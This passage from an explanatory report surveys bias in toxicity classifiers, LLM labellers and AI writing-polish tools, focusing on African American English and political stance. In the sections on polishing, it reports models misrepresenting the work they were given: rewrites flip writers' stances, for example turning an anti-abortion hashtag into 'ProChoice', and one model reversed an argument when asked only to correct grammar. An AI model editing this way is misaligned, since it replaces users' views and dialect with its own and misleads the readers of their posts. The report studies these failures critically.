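Xu and colleagues tested what happens when such labels guide a text generator. They applied the four methods to GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50.

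The test texts included non-toxic tweets in AAE, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and non-toxic tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. The increase was also disproportionately large on AAE. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, and under the strongest GeDi setting it was nearly 400 times as high. Crowd workers who compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in AAE.

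Welbl and colleagues found similar losses in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. In their main test, they filtered the training data, at the strictest setting removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.05, which left 22% of the corpus. The resulting model was worse at predicting all kinds of text, but its losses were greater on AAE than on White-aligned English, and greater on text about female actors than male actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, losses were greatest on text about Hispanic Americans, which the model had predicted best before filtering.

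The same study gives a reason to distrust automatic scores as a measure of the damage. After filtering, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of White-aligned prompts. Human raters judged 100 continuations per dialect and found very little toxicity in either, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in Perspective's results probably came at least partly from the classifier. Of the filtered model's outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

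Perplexity can also hide bias, particularly in systems that choose among several outputs. Suppose a filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text. It can then lower a text's probability by at most a factor of 1/ε, so the model's loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by at most −(1/*n*) ln ε for a text of *n* tokens. With 50 tokens and an ε of 0.1, that is 2.3/50, or about 0.05. A filter that rejected each text about women with 90% probability and accepted every text about men would therefore barely change the loss.

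These experiments only suggest what a rewriter does, because neither study gave a model a draft to edit. The models continued a text or predicted its words. A rewriter has the draft in its input and can copy AAE wording that it would rarely produce unprompted. But the two tasks share a mechanism. If dialect raises a text's toxicity score, a rewriter trained or selected for low scores will do better by removing the dialect.

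The reward models that developers use to train general assistants have a related problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in AAE and mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on AAE texts, often scored those texts lower, and favoured mainstream English in replies to AAE prompts. This test is closer to how developers build today's rewriting tools, but it covers conversation rather than editing.

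### Why automatic debiasing fell short

If a classifier has learned a false link between dialect and toxicity, a developer might try to remove the link without collecting new labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on the larger of the two tweet collections in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. Their ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of non-toxic AAE tweets. One method trained it alongside a second model that was given only the dialect estimates, so that the main classifier would rely on other evidence. This lowered the rate to 16.1%. Other methods discarded part of the training data. The best of these kept only the third that was hardest to classify and lowered the rate to 13.7%.

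Even that improvement did not extend to the disparity between Black and white authors. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. After training on the hard examples, it flagged fewer tweets from both groups (11.7% and 6.4%), but the ratio rose to 1.84. Reducing the weight of swear words lowered the share of non-toxic tweets with profanity that the classifier flagged from 64.7% to 43.7%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%.

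Researchers developed these methods for tasks such as reading comprehension, in which the labels are mostly right but the model predicts them using a shortcut. Toxicity labels can be wrong, and a classifier that predicts them well will repeat the errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the labels. They used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to translate AAE tweets marked toxic into White-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet as non-toxic if a classifier rated its translation non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-toxic AAE tweets, and the ratio between Black and white authors fell to 1.53.

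Relabelling worked better than the other methods, but a large gap remained. The researchers agreed with only 84% of the 50 changes they checked by hand, and they warned against using machine translation this way in practice. The test labels also came from the original annotators, so the false-positive rates are only approximate.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that the problem persisted after this work. They tested six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube reviews and spoken interviews. Even after they controlled for grammar and other features of the language, most of the tools tended to rate text with more African American English (AAE) expressions as more toxic or negative, though the effect was weaker in the interviews. A version of the classifier Detoxify labeled "unbiased" gave "I can't forget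 you" a score of 0.02 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.53, although neither sentence contains an insult, a swear word or the name of a group.

### Whether a classifier's politics matter

A classifier might also favour one political side. To test this, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They had already removed potentially hateful posts and articles, so any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. They then trained every copy on the same hate speech labels. The copies performed almost equally well overall, but differed in how well they detected hate against particular groups. The table gives their scores out of 100 for six groups.

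| Further training | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning models at detecting hate against men and white people. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Both left-leaning models beat both right-leaning ones by one or two points on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst on hate against men. Combining models with different leanings gave better overall results than any single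 model.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, later tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Idefics families, changing the models' politics with instructions instead of training. Each model judged the same content while playing each of 400 personas, which were chosen because they produced extreme answers on a political questionnaire. Llama-3.1-70B called 36.7% of texts hateful with left-libertarian personas and 31.5% with right-authoritarian ones. Its accuracy was about the same, at 77.9% and 78.9%, because with left-libertarian personas it caught more hate but also wrongly flagged more texts. When judging abuse aimed at political groups, models tended to defend their persona's side and play down harm in opposing views.

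A civility rewriting tool might therefore keep or remove an insult depending on whom it targets and what instructions the scoring model has received. However, the personas were deliberately extreme, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model's default behaviour. Neither study tested whether a classifier rates a conservative's post as more toxic than an equally rude post by a progressive, which is the question closest to the complaint that civility tools silence conservatives. Testing this would require matched pairs of posts.

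### Language models as toxicity labellers

Yue and Vance (2026) report in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Perspective stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and will close at the end of the year. They expect general-purpose language models to replace it in research, where many people already use them to label text. A language model needs no special training for this, since the user can describe toxicity in a prompt and ask the model to judge the text. These models have learned from far more text than the older classifiers, so one might expect them to recognize AAE as a dialect and not as rudeness.

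The dialect gap has nevertheless persisted. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in SAE and an AAE version of each with the same content. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Every model also rated the AAE versions as angrier, by an average of 15 points.

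This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the 2019 tweets, since the paired messages differ only in dialect. But there are only 20 pairs, and Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may sound more uniform than real messages. The models also judged texts in mixed batches of ten, which could have made the contrast between dialects more noticeable. In a separate set of self-introductions, the gap for professional tone was far larger, at 77 points. That gap may matter more when models polish text than when they rewrite it to be civil.

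The evidence on identity terms is more mixed. Specialised classifiers still often flag harmless mentions of minorities. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One harmless text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that the names of most minority groups raised hate scores on non-hateful text, though the effect was small for some groups and OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

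Comparisons like these can mislead when the texts about each group differ. For example, *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 89.6% on hate about religion and 78.3% on hate about sexuality, using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The texts about sexuality may have been harder to classify. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) removed this problem by inserting the names of seven groups into the same 421 sentences. Differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared in the four language models they tested, all of which were in use in September 2026. The larger test set that the sentences came from did show gaps, mostly because it includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. People who use such words about themselves may still have their posts flagged.

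Wang and Song also found a gap in the opposite direction. Two of the models, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations often described hatred of women as one person's dislike of another. Hy4 treated "like you" as aimed at an individual when the sentence was about women, but as an attack on a group when it was about trans people. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A civility rewriter that relied on these scores could soften an attack on trans people and leave the same attack on women unchanged.

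Yue and Vance identified a bias against comments that address someone directly, which is separate from bias related to a group's name or dialect. They compared language models' labels with crowd ratings of 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the comments that the other raters considered non-toxic. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

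All seven models in the study had this tendency. Even when Yue and Vance adjusted each model to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the models flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Showing Haiku the comment being answered did not remove the tendency. Replies address other people more often than opening posts do, and even more often deeper in a thread, so Haiku found more toxicity in deeper replies, while the crowd found slightly less.

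A tool that used Haiku's labels would be more likely to flag "you voted to close our school" than "they voted to close our school". The study did not compare political or racial groups, but this error would affect them unequally if one group's members spend more time replying to opponents or addressing officials. Checking overall agreement with human labels would not reliably reveal the error. When the models flagged equal numbers of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with the human labels but also distorted the trend within threads the most.

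## What polishing does to a writer's politics

Polishing, unlike rewriting for civility, should not change a post's message. If it consistently changes the politics of posts, the cause must be the model, its standing instructions, or an error in the scoring.

Four studies have looked at whether polishing changes a writer's apparent politics, and their main results seem to conflict. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that polished posts mostly shift in a liberal direction, and Sourati and colleagues found that polished speeches look more Democratic. Röttger and colleagues found that readers thought AI-assisted writers were more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays.

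### Which way texts move

Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models improve the tweets in their first collection and turn the single-sentence arguments in their second into posts. The second task is closer to drafting than to polishing. The collections covered 13 topics in all, with abortion appearing in both. For both tasks, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to write clearly while "keeping the user's voice and meaning".

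The paper's main example is Gemma 3 12B. Its rewrites of the tweets shifted in favour of abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and acknowledging climate change, and against atheism. All six shifts were statistically significant. The other models behaved similarly, although a few showed no clear shift on a particular topic.

The paper's appendix also counts the rewrites that changed a text's side. These are the easiest results to compare across topics, though the main averages exclude them. The table shows how often two of the models changed a text's side, and how many of the nine models moved more texts to "in favour" than to "against".

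| Topic | Models favouring "in favour" | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tweets* | | | | | |
| Feminism | 9 of 9 | 61% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 9 of 9 | 57% | 6% | 15% | 1% |
| Abortion | 9 of 9 | 17% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 9 of 9 | 12% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
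| Donald Trump | 7 of 9 | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1 of 9 | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| *Arguments* | | | | | |
| Abortion | 9 of 9 | 44% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Gun control | 9 of 9 | 32% | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Nuclear energy | 9 of 9 | 27% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 9 of 9 | 26% | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Minimum wage | 9 of 9 | 10% | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Cloning | 7 of 9 | 8% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
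| School uniforms | 8 of 9 | 7% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 0 of 9 | 0% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Some of these changes are probably scoring errors. The researchers used only originals that their classifiers had labeled correctly, but a rewrite could receive any label. Random error alone would therefore make some texts appear to switch sides, in both directions. It would not make 61% of anti-feminist tweets appear feminist while almost none switched the other way.

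Other changes look like failures to understand the writer. One person called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" in a tweet that ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, missed the sarcasm and rewrote the tweet as a warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. If sceptics use more sarcasm than believers, a model that reads everything literally will shift posts towards the believers even if it has no political leaning. The researchers did not count how many posts were sarcastic.

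The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested, suggest that misreading explains part of the shift. Luna reversed anti-feminist and climate-sceptic tweets less than a third as often as Gemma did. It reversed arguments against gun control about two-thirds as often as Gemma, and arguments against a minimum wage about four-fifths as often. Those arguments are written more plainly, with less irony to miss. Larger models don't always do better, though. Qwen3-32B reversed 36% of anti-feminist tweets, compared with 30% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

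### Speeches that sound more Democratic

Sourati and colleagues instead looked for a political shift with their classifiers of congressional speeches. They balanced the 710 speakers by party, sex and age group, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite long extracts from each speaker's speeches. Typical requests were to rephrase the text or use "the best syntax and grammar".

The classifiers' guesses shifted towards Democrats, including for speeches by Republicans. The reported effect size was *d* = 1.35, meaning a difference of 1.35 standard deviations, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. The guesses also shifted towards older speakers (*d* = 1.09) and, to a lesser extent, male speakers (*d* = 0.37).

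The researchers trained the classifiers many times and counted how many guesses switched in each direction in each run. The effect size is the difference between the two counts relative to the variation between runs. A large value means that the Democratic shift appeared consistently, but it doesn't measure what share of Republicans sounded like Democrats afterwards. Every run draws on the same 710 speakers, so more runs don't make the sample larger.

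The age classifiers did especially poorly on the rewritten speeches. Their F1 score was 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing, so they could no longer tell the age groups apart. Most of their errors were towards "older".

It is also unclear what made a speech sound Democratic. In the original speeches, Republicans used more adverbs than Democrats, so a tool that cut adverbs from every speech could make all the speakers look more Democratic without changing any policy position. Among American voters, older people and men lean Republican, so a voice that sounds older, male and Democratic doesn't match any obvious constituency and may simply be typical of formal prose.

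The three models are also old. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, and few people would choose any of the three today. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide better evidence about recent models and ordinary posts. The two studies found a shift in the same direction using very different methods, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Liberal or merely positive

A tendency toward positive wording could produce many of the same results as a liberal bias. On seven of the 13 topics, the liberal position in American politics is also the one labelled "in favour": abortion, climate change, feminism, Clinton, gun control, marijuana and the minimum wage. A model that tended to endorse things would shift text on all seven in the liberal direction, regardless of any political bias.

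The other topics help to separate the two explanations. All nine models moved texts on the death penalty towards "against", the liberal position, which supports a liberal leaning. Nuclear energy is evidence against that leaning, because all nine models moved texts in favour of it and American conservatives have generally supported it more than liberals have. The tweets about Trump are weaker evidence against it. Gemma 3 12B's average shift was towards him, but the model reversed about as many tweets in each direction. Cloning and school uniforms don't divide the parties clearly enough to be useful.

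Eight of the nine models shifted tweets against atheism, which neither explanation predicts. A liberal leaning would shift them in favour, since American atheists mostly vote Democratic, and so would a habit of endorsing the topic.

The rewrites suggest that these shifts happen because the models replace mockery with something pleasant. Much of the case for atheism in these tweets consists of mocking religion, so a model that does this ends up praising religion. When someone posted that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma 3 12B returned a post saying that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". The same tendency helped Trump when a supporter gloated that liberals disliked his rise in the polls. Ministral's version included the phrase "our shared dreams, values, and victory", and the score rose from 0.709 to 0.982. The tendency also helped Clinton when someone asked whether the country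 was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and Qwen3-32B described such a candidate as "a testament to resilience".

So the models may favor a pleasant tone whether or not it supports the topic named in the label. This could also explain the death penalty result, since it is hard to write warmly about executions. The other studies found a similar tone. Röttger and colleagues report that AI help made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale and 3.7 points less angry. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words but also 24% to 38% more negative words, so they were adding emotional language in general as well as cheerfulness. The students' own revisions usually changed each category of emotional words by less than 5%.

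Abdulhai and colleagues read the revisions and concluded that the models had pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. As with nuclear energy, the shift looks more like optimism about technology than support for a party. The researchers do not report how many essays changed sides.

The gun control results are some of the study's best evidence of a liberal leaning, because they are the hardest to explain by tone. Supporters of gun control focus on shootings and deaths, while opponents often appeal to freedom and self-defence. A model biased towards pleasant language should therefore shift texts against gun control, if it shifted them at all. Instead, all nine models shifted texts in favour of it, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reversed 37% of the opposing arguments.

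The wording of the request could also matter. The prompt "Turn this argument about gun control into a post" names gun control, which might encourage a model to argue for it. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this, but an auditor could do so by replacing "gun control" with "gun rights" in half of the requests. If the models then moved posts towards gun rights, the shift would come from endorsing whatever the request named. If they still moved posts towards gun control, that would be much stronger evidence of a liberal leaning.

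On present evidence, both explanations are probably true. Positive wording explains the shifts on atheism and nuclear energy better than politics does, while politics better explains the shift on gun control. Either way, the writer gets back an opinion they didn't hold. For example, when an opponent of abortion used the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder", Llama 3.1 8B returned a version that ended with "ProChoice".

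### How the polished writer comes across

The main study by Röttger and colleagues directly measured what readers thought of the writers, which a classifier's score doesn't show. It had 1,501 writers and 10,017 blind readers. Each writer gave an opinion on three propositions from a pool of 100, which included equal numbers that clearly matched left-wing and right-wing views in Britain. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o produced the AI version.

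On 100-point scales, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Their paragraphs also seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers thought AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer, more likely to be native English speakers and slightly more likely to be White.

Among the demographic traits, education had an odds ratio of 5.3, meaning that AI help multiplied the odds of a reader choosing a higher educational level by that amount. If readers had an even chance of placing a writer above some level without AI help, they would do so about 84% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 4.4 for income and only 1.1 for being White. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the share of writers guessed to be White from 80% to about 81.5%.

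Röttger and colleagues compared these impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI help made the readers' judgments less accurate. This contradicts a natural defence of these tools, that polishing makes a clumsy writer's true views clear.

The headline numbers overstate the effect of polishing because they also cover ghostwritten paragraphs. Averaged over the 20 qualities that readers rated on 100-point scales, the change was 10.5 points when the model was given only a rating and 10.2 when it was given bullet points. When it was given the full paragraph, the change was 6.0 points if asked to "improve" it and 4.8 if asked to "rewrite" it. If extremity followed the same pattern, polishing would make a writer seem a little under three points more extreme, rather than 4.5. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to what someone using a polishing tool should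 expect.

AI help raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident (the 10th percentile), but by only 2.6 points for those at the 90th percentile. Most people's writing therefore ended up within a narrower, more confident range. Polishing hides the most about how hesitant writers feel, because readers can no longer tell a tentative opinion from a firm one. If hesitant writing were more common among supporters of one party, polishing would change their writing more than that of other parties' supporters, even if the model treated every paragraph the same way.

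The three models differed little, with average changes of 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. No two models produced significant changes in opposite directions on any quality. Tsirtsis and colleagues found much larger differences between models, but they measured politics, and several of their models were small.

### Stronger opinions and missing ones

Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found less extreme views in essays written with heavy help from a language model. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to have the model write any of it. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access.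 This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without access were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The experiment provides weaker evidence than random assignment usually would. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essays, and they might have written neutral ones without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge each essay's position. In addition, the essay question isn't partisan.

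Even if the result holds, it applies mostly to ghostwriting. Many heavy users had the model generate an essay on an open question, and a chatbot that isn't given a position to argue will often list considerations on both sides. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the model always had the writer's position to work from, so it could argue for that position more fluently and with fewer doubts than the writer had.

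When a writer has already taken a position, a model's revision can keep the conclusion but remove much of the reasoning that made it moderate. In one of the student essays on self-driving cars, the student listed four arguments against the cars, granted that "both sides make valid points", and concluded in favour of them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, replaced the four objections with a remark that the technology was "imperfect" and called continued investment "the responsible course".

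Asking for lighter edits did not reliably preserve what the writer had said. Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument when asked to correct only the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Losing "I" and "my" matters in political writing. If "I lost my job after the plant closed" becomes "plant closures cause job losses," personal testimony turns into a more formal, general claim that anyone could make, and the writer's reason for caring is lost.

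The studies also measured different properties of a text, and the same posts can become both more extreme and more liberal. Suppose that posts by opponents of a liberal policy average 0.30 on the stance scale and posts by supporters average 0.70, and that polishing moves these averages to 0.27 and 0.83. The posts become more extreme, because their average distance from 0.50 rises from 0.20 to 0.28. They also become more liberal, because their average stance rises from 0.50 to 0.55. In the terms used earlier, the directional shift is 0.05 and the pull to the centre is −0.08.

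Neutral texts could become more common in the same collection if the tool turned a few hesitant posts into balanced summaries and strengthened all the others. An auditor who counted neutral posts would then report that polishing moderates people, while one who averaged the distances would report that it makes them extreme, even though both had calculated correctly.

Readers may also call a writer "extreme" partly because the writer sounds confident. In the ratings that Röttger and colleagues collected, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident, with a correlation of 0.60. Removing "I think" and "perhaps" could therefore make a writer look more radical without changing the policy they support.

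### Why writers accept the changes

Writers could undo all of this before posting, but in the study by Röttger and colleagues, they edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. Most edits were tiny. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the model's version, where 1 means identical.

When asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion, writers chose the AI version over their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. In just over half of these cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better than their own did.

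On average, writers rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. They wanted the clarity and may not have noticed, or not minded enough, that the paragraph also sounded more radical. Abdulhai and colleagues found similarly mixed reactions. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without a model.

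Participants in a paid study have little reason to read every line closely. Someone posting under their real name to colleagues or neighbours might be more careful. They would surely notice a hashtag for the other side, but a shift from "might help" to "will help" is easier to miss. Small changes like this are the most likely to reach readers, and Tsirtsis and colleagues model how they could accumulate across a social network.

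### Where a political leaning could come from

The simplest explanation is that a model's own opinions influence its edits. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the statements on the same scale as the posts. Models whose statements were more supportive of a topic also tended to shift people's posts further in its favour, with a correlation of 0.41.

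A correlation of 0.41 means that the models' stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The calculation uses 30 combinations of five models and six topics, but these are not independent, because the models gave similar opinions and shifted posts in similar ways. One unusual topic can therefore have a large influence on the result. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but shifted posts against it, so an auditor who only asked a model for its opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

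The nine models came from American, French and Chinese companies, yet they all moved texts in the same direction on most topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be the cause. For example, if supporters of gun control have written more of the polished prose online, a model that polishes a post about guns may also make it more like what they write. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine the training data.

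Röttger and colleagues point instead to the human ratings used in training, since raters may like writing that seems informed, confident and upbeat. That preference would explain the cheerful tone and greater certainty, but it would explain a liberal shift only if the raters were liberal or associated good writing with liberal opinions.

### Whether a left leaning is inevitable

Developers train assistants to be harmless and honest, and a more ambitious argument holds that they could avoid a left leaning only by tolerating more harm or more falsehood. Being harmless involves avoiding cruelty and protecting vulnerable people, which the left tends to emphasise. Being honest involves following the evidence, and on a topic such as climate change the scientific consensus is closer to what the left says. If this is right, a model that meets both standards will often sound left-wing, and people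 who complain about its liberal bias are objecting to the standards themselves.

Moral foundations theory, an influential account in psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite Facebook posts by people who had taken a questionnaire on these values. Classifiers were much more likely to judge from the rewritten posts than from the originals that the writer cared strongly about preventing harm (*d* = 1.54). The researchers suggest this may be because models are trained to be helpful and harmless.

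But the same experiment found increases for purity (*d* = 0.59) and loyalty (*d* = 0.29), which conservatives usually value more than liberals do. The increase for purity was about as large as that for fairness (*d* = 0.53). The models made people sound more moral in general, with particular emphasis on care, rather than simply shifting them toward liberal values.

People with different politics also disagree about what counts as harm. An opponent of abortion believes that abortion kills a child, and a supporter of long prison sentences may want to protect future victims. A developer who tells a model to avoid harm still has to decide, or let raters decide, whose view of harm it will follow. In the tweets about atheism, the models replaced mockery of Christianity with praise, which shows that protecting people from insult can help a conservative cause.

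The appeal to honesty has a similar problem. Evidence can settle whether the planet is warming, but not whether the state should execute murderers, and all nine models shifted texts on the death penalty. On some questions, the evidence also supports conservative positions. Conservative supporters of nuclear power, for example, often point out that it has caused far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity.

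The argument is weakest when applied to polishing, because it concerns what a model should say in its own answers, and a polished post is still the writer's statement. A model can answer honestly that climate change is real and still correct the spelling of someone who denies it, just as a human copyeditor can. Turning a sceptic's post into a call for climate action misrepresents the sceptic, so honesty is a reason against that edit. Harmlessness might justify declining to polish a threat, but it is no reason to weaken an argument against the minimum wage.

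A defender could reply that a model trained to avoid harsh statements may avoid them everywhere, including in other people's text. This is a reasonable explanation of how the shift might arise, but it describes a side effect that developers could try to reduce, not an unavoidable result of training.

The measurements also indicate that the size of a model's political leaning, and on some topics its direction, depends on choices that developers and platforms make, though perhaps some leaning will always remain. Gemma 3 12B reversed 61% of anti-feminist tweets and gpt-oss-20b reversed 17%, although Google and OpenAI both train their models to be harmless and honest. Tsirtsis and colleagues used conservative system prompts to reverse Gemma's shift on abortion without changing the model's training. Those prompts had their clearest effects on the topics of Clinton and Trump.

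None of the four studies tested the argument directly. That would require giving the same drafts to a model before and after its harmlessness training, with everything else held constant. If the liberal shift appeared only afterwards, the training would be responsible, but if it was already there, it would come from the text the model first learned to write from.

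## How dialect and cultural markers are edited out

When a language model polishes text, it can keep the writer's opinion but remove the grammar, greetings and turns of phrase that show where the writer comes from. Speakers of African American English (AAE) and people who write Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English can lose more of these markers than people who already write Standard American English (SAE).

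### Why dialect looks like error

Language models learn from text in which standard English vastly outnumbers AAE. Nothing in that text tells a model whether a rare construction is a mistake or a rule of another dialect. An older method of automatic correction, the noisy-channel model, makes the consequence easy to see. Given a draft *x*, the corrector picks the sentence *y* with the highest value of

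*P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

where *P*(*y*) is how common the sentence *y* is, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the chance that someone who meant to write *y* would produce *x*.

Suppose a draft sentence is in African American English (AAE) and its Standard American English (SAE) equivalent is 100 times as common. The corrector is set to use a 90% probability that a writer who meant the AAE sentence would type it exactly, and a 2% probability that a writer who meant the SAE sentence would type the AAE version by accident. Multiplying each version's relative frequency by its probability gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for keeping the draft and 100 × 0.02 = 2 for replacing it, so the corrector replaces it. If the frequencies came from this writer's own messages, where the two versions might be equally common, the corrector would keep the draft, because keeping it would score 0.9 and replacing it would score 0.02.

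A language model doesn't calculate these two numbers separately, but similar factors affect its output. Standard wording is more probable to begin with, and a request to polish a draft implies that the draft contains mistakes. Asking for a "more professional" text probably strengthens the effect, since Törnberg found that language models rate AAE as much less professional than SAE with the same content.

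Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine open models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). In 93% of the pairs, the models were less certain about what would come next in the AAE version. To check whether this was caused by how the models split unfamiliar spellings such as "buildin" into pieces, Yang had them read one character at a time, but the figure stayed at 93%. Yang also compared how each text would change a model's parameters during training. The changes from an SAE text and its AAE equivalent differed more in direction than those from two unrelated SAE texts, which suggests that training on SAE teaches a model less about AAE than one might hope.

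Training on human ratings may also push models towards SAE, though the evidence is mixed. Mire and colleagues found that reward models often scored AAE texts lower. In Yang's tests, the penalties varied with the task and the model, and isolated words found only in AAE scored higher than isolated words found only in SAE.

### What a standard version loses

In AAE, "Ain't nobody coming to fix that light" means that nobody is coming. The two negative words, "ain't" and "nobody", express a single negation, a pattern linguists call negative concord. A reader who canceled the two negatives would get the opposite meaning. Standard Spanish uses the same pattern in "no viene nadie". According to ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource on AAE, negative concord is also common in many vernacular varieties of American English.

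The sentence also puts "ain't" before its subject, as in a question. *An Optimality Theoretic Approach to Variation in Negative Inversion in AAVE* (Sells, Rickford and Wasow, 1996) discusses a similar sentence, "Can't nobody beat 'em", which has the word order of a question but the falling intonation and meaning of an emphatic statement. Southern White English also has this inversion. *Negative inversion and negative movement in African American English* argues that the inversion depends on negative concord and is therefore not possible in mainstream English.

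An editor working in Standard American English (SAE) has to write something like "Nobody is coming to fix that light", which keeps the claim but may lose some of the emphasis. The linguist Lisa Green points out in *Inversion in African American English* that negative concord alone is no more emphatic than a single negative, so any extra force probably comes from the inversion. An editor could restore some of it with "nobody at all". But no SAE wording can show that the writer is talking to a neighbour in a dialect they share, which may be part of the point of a complaint about a street light.

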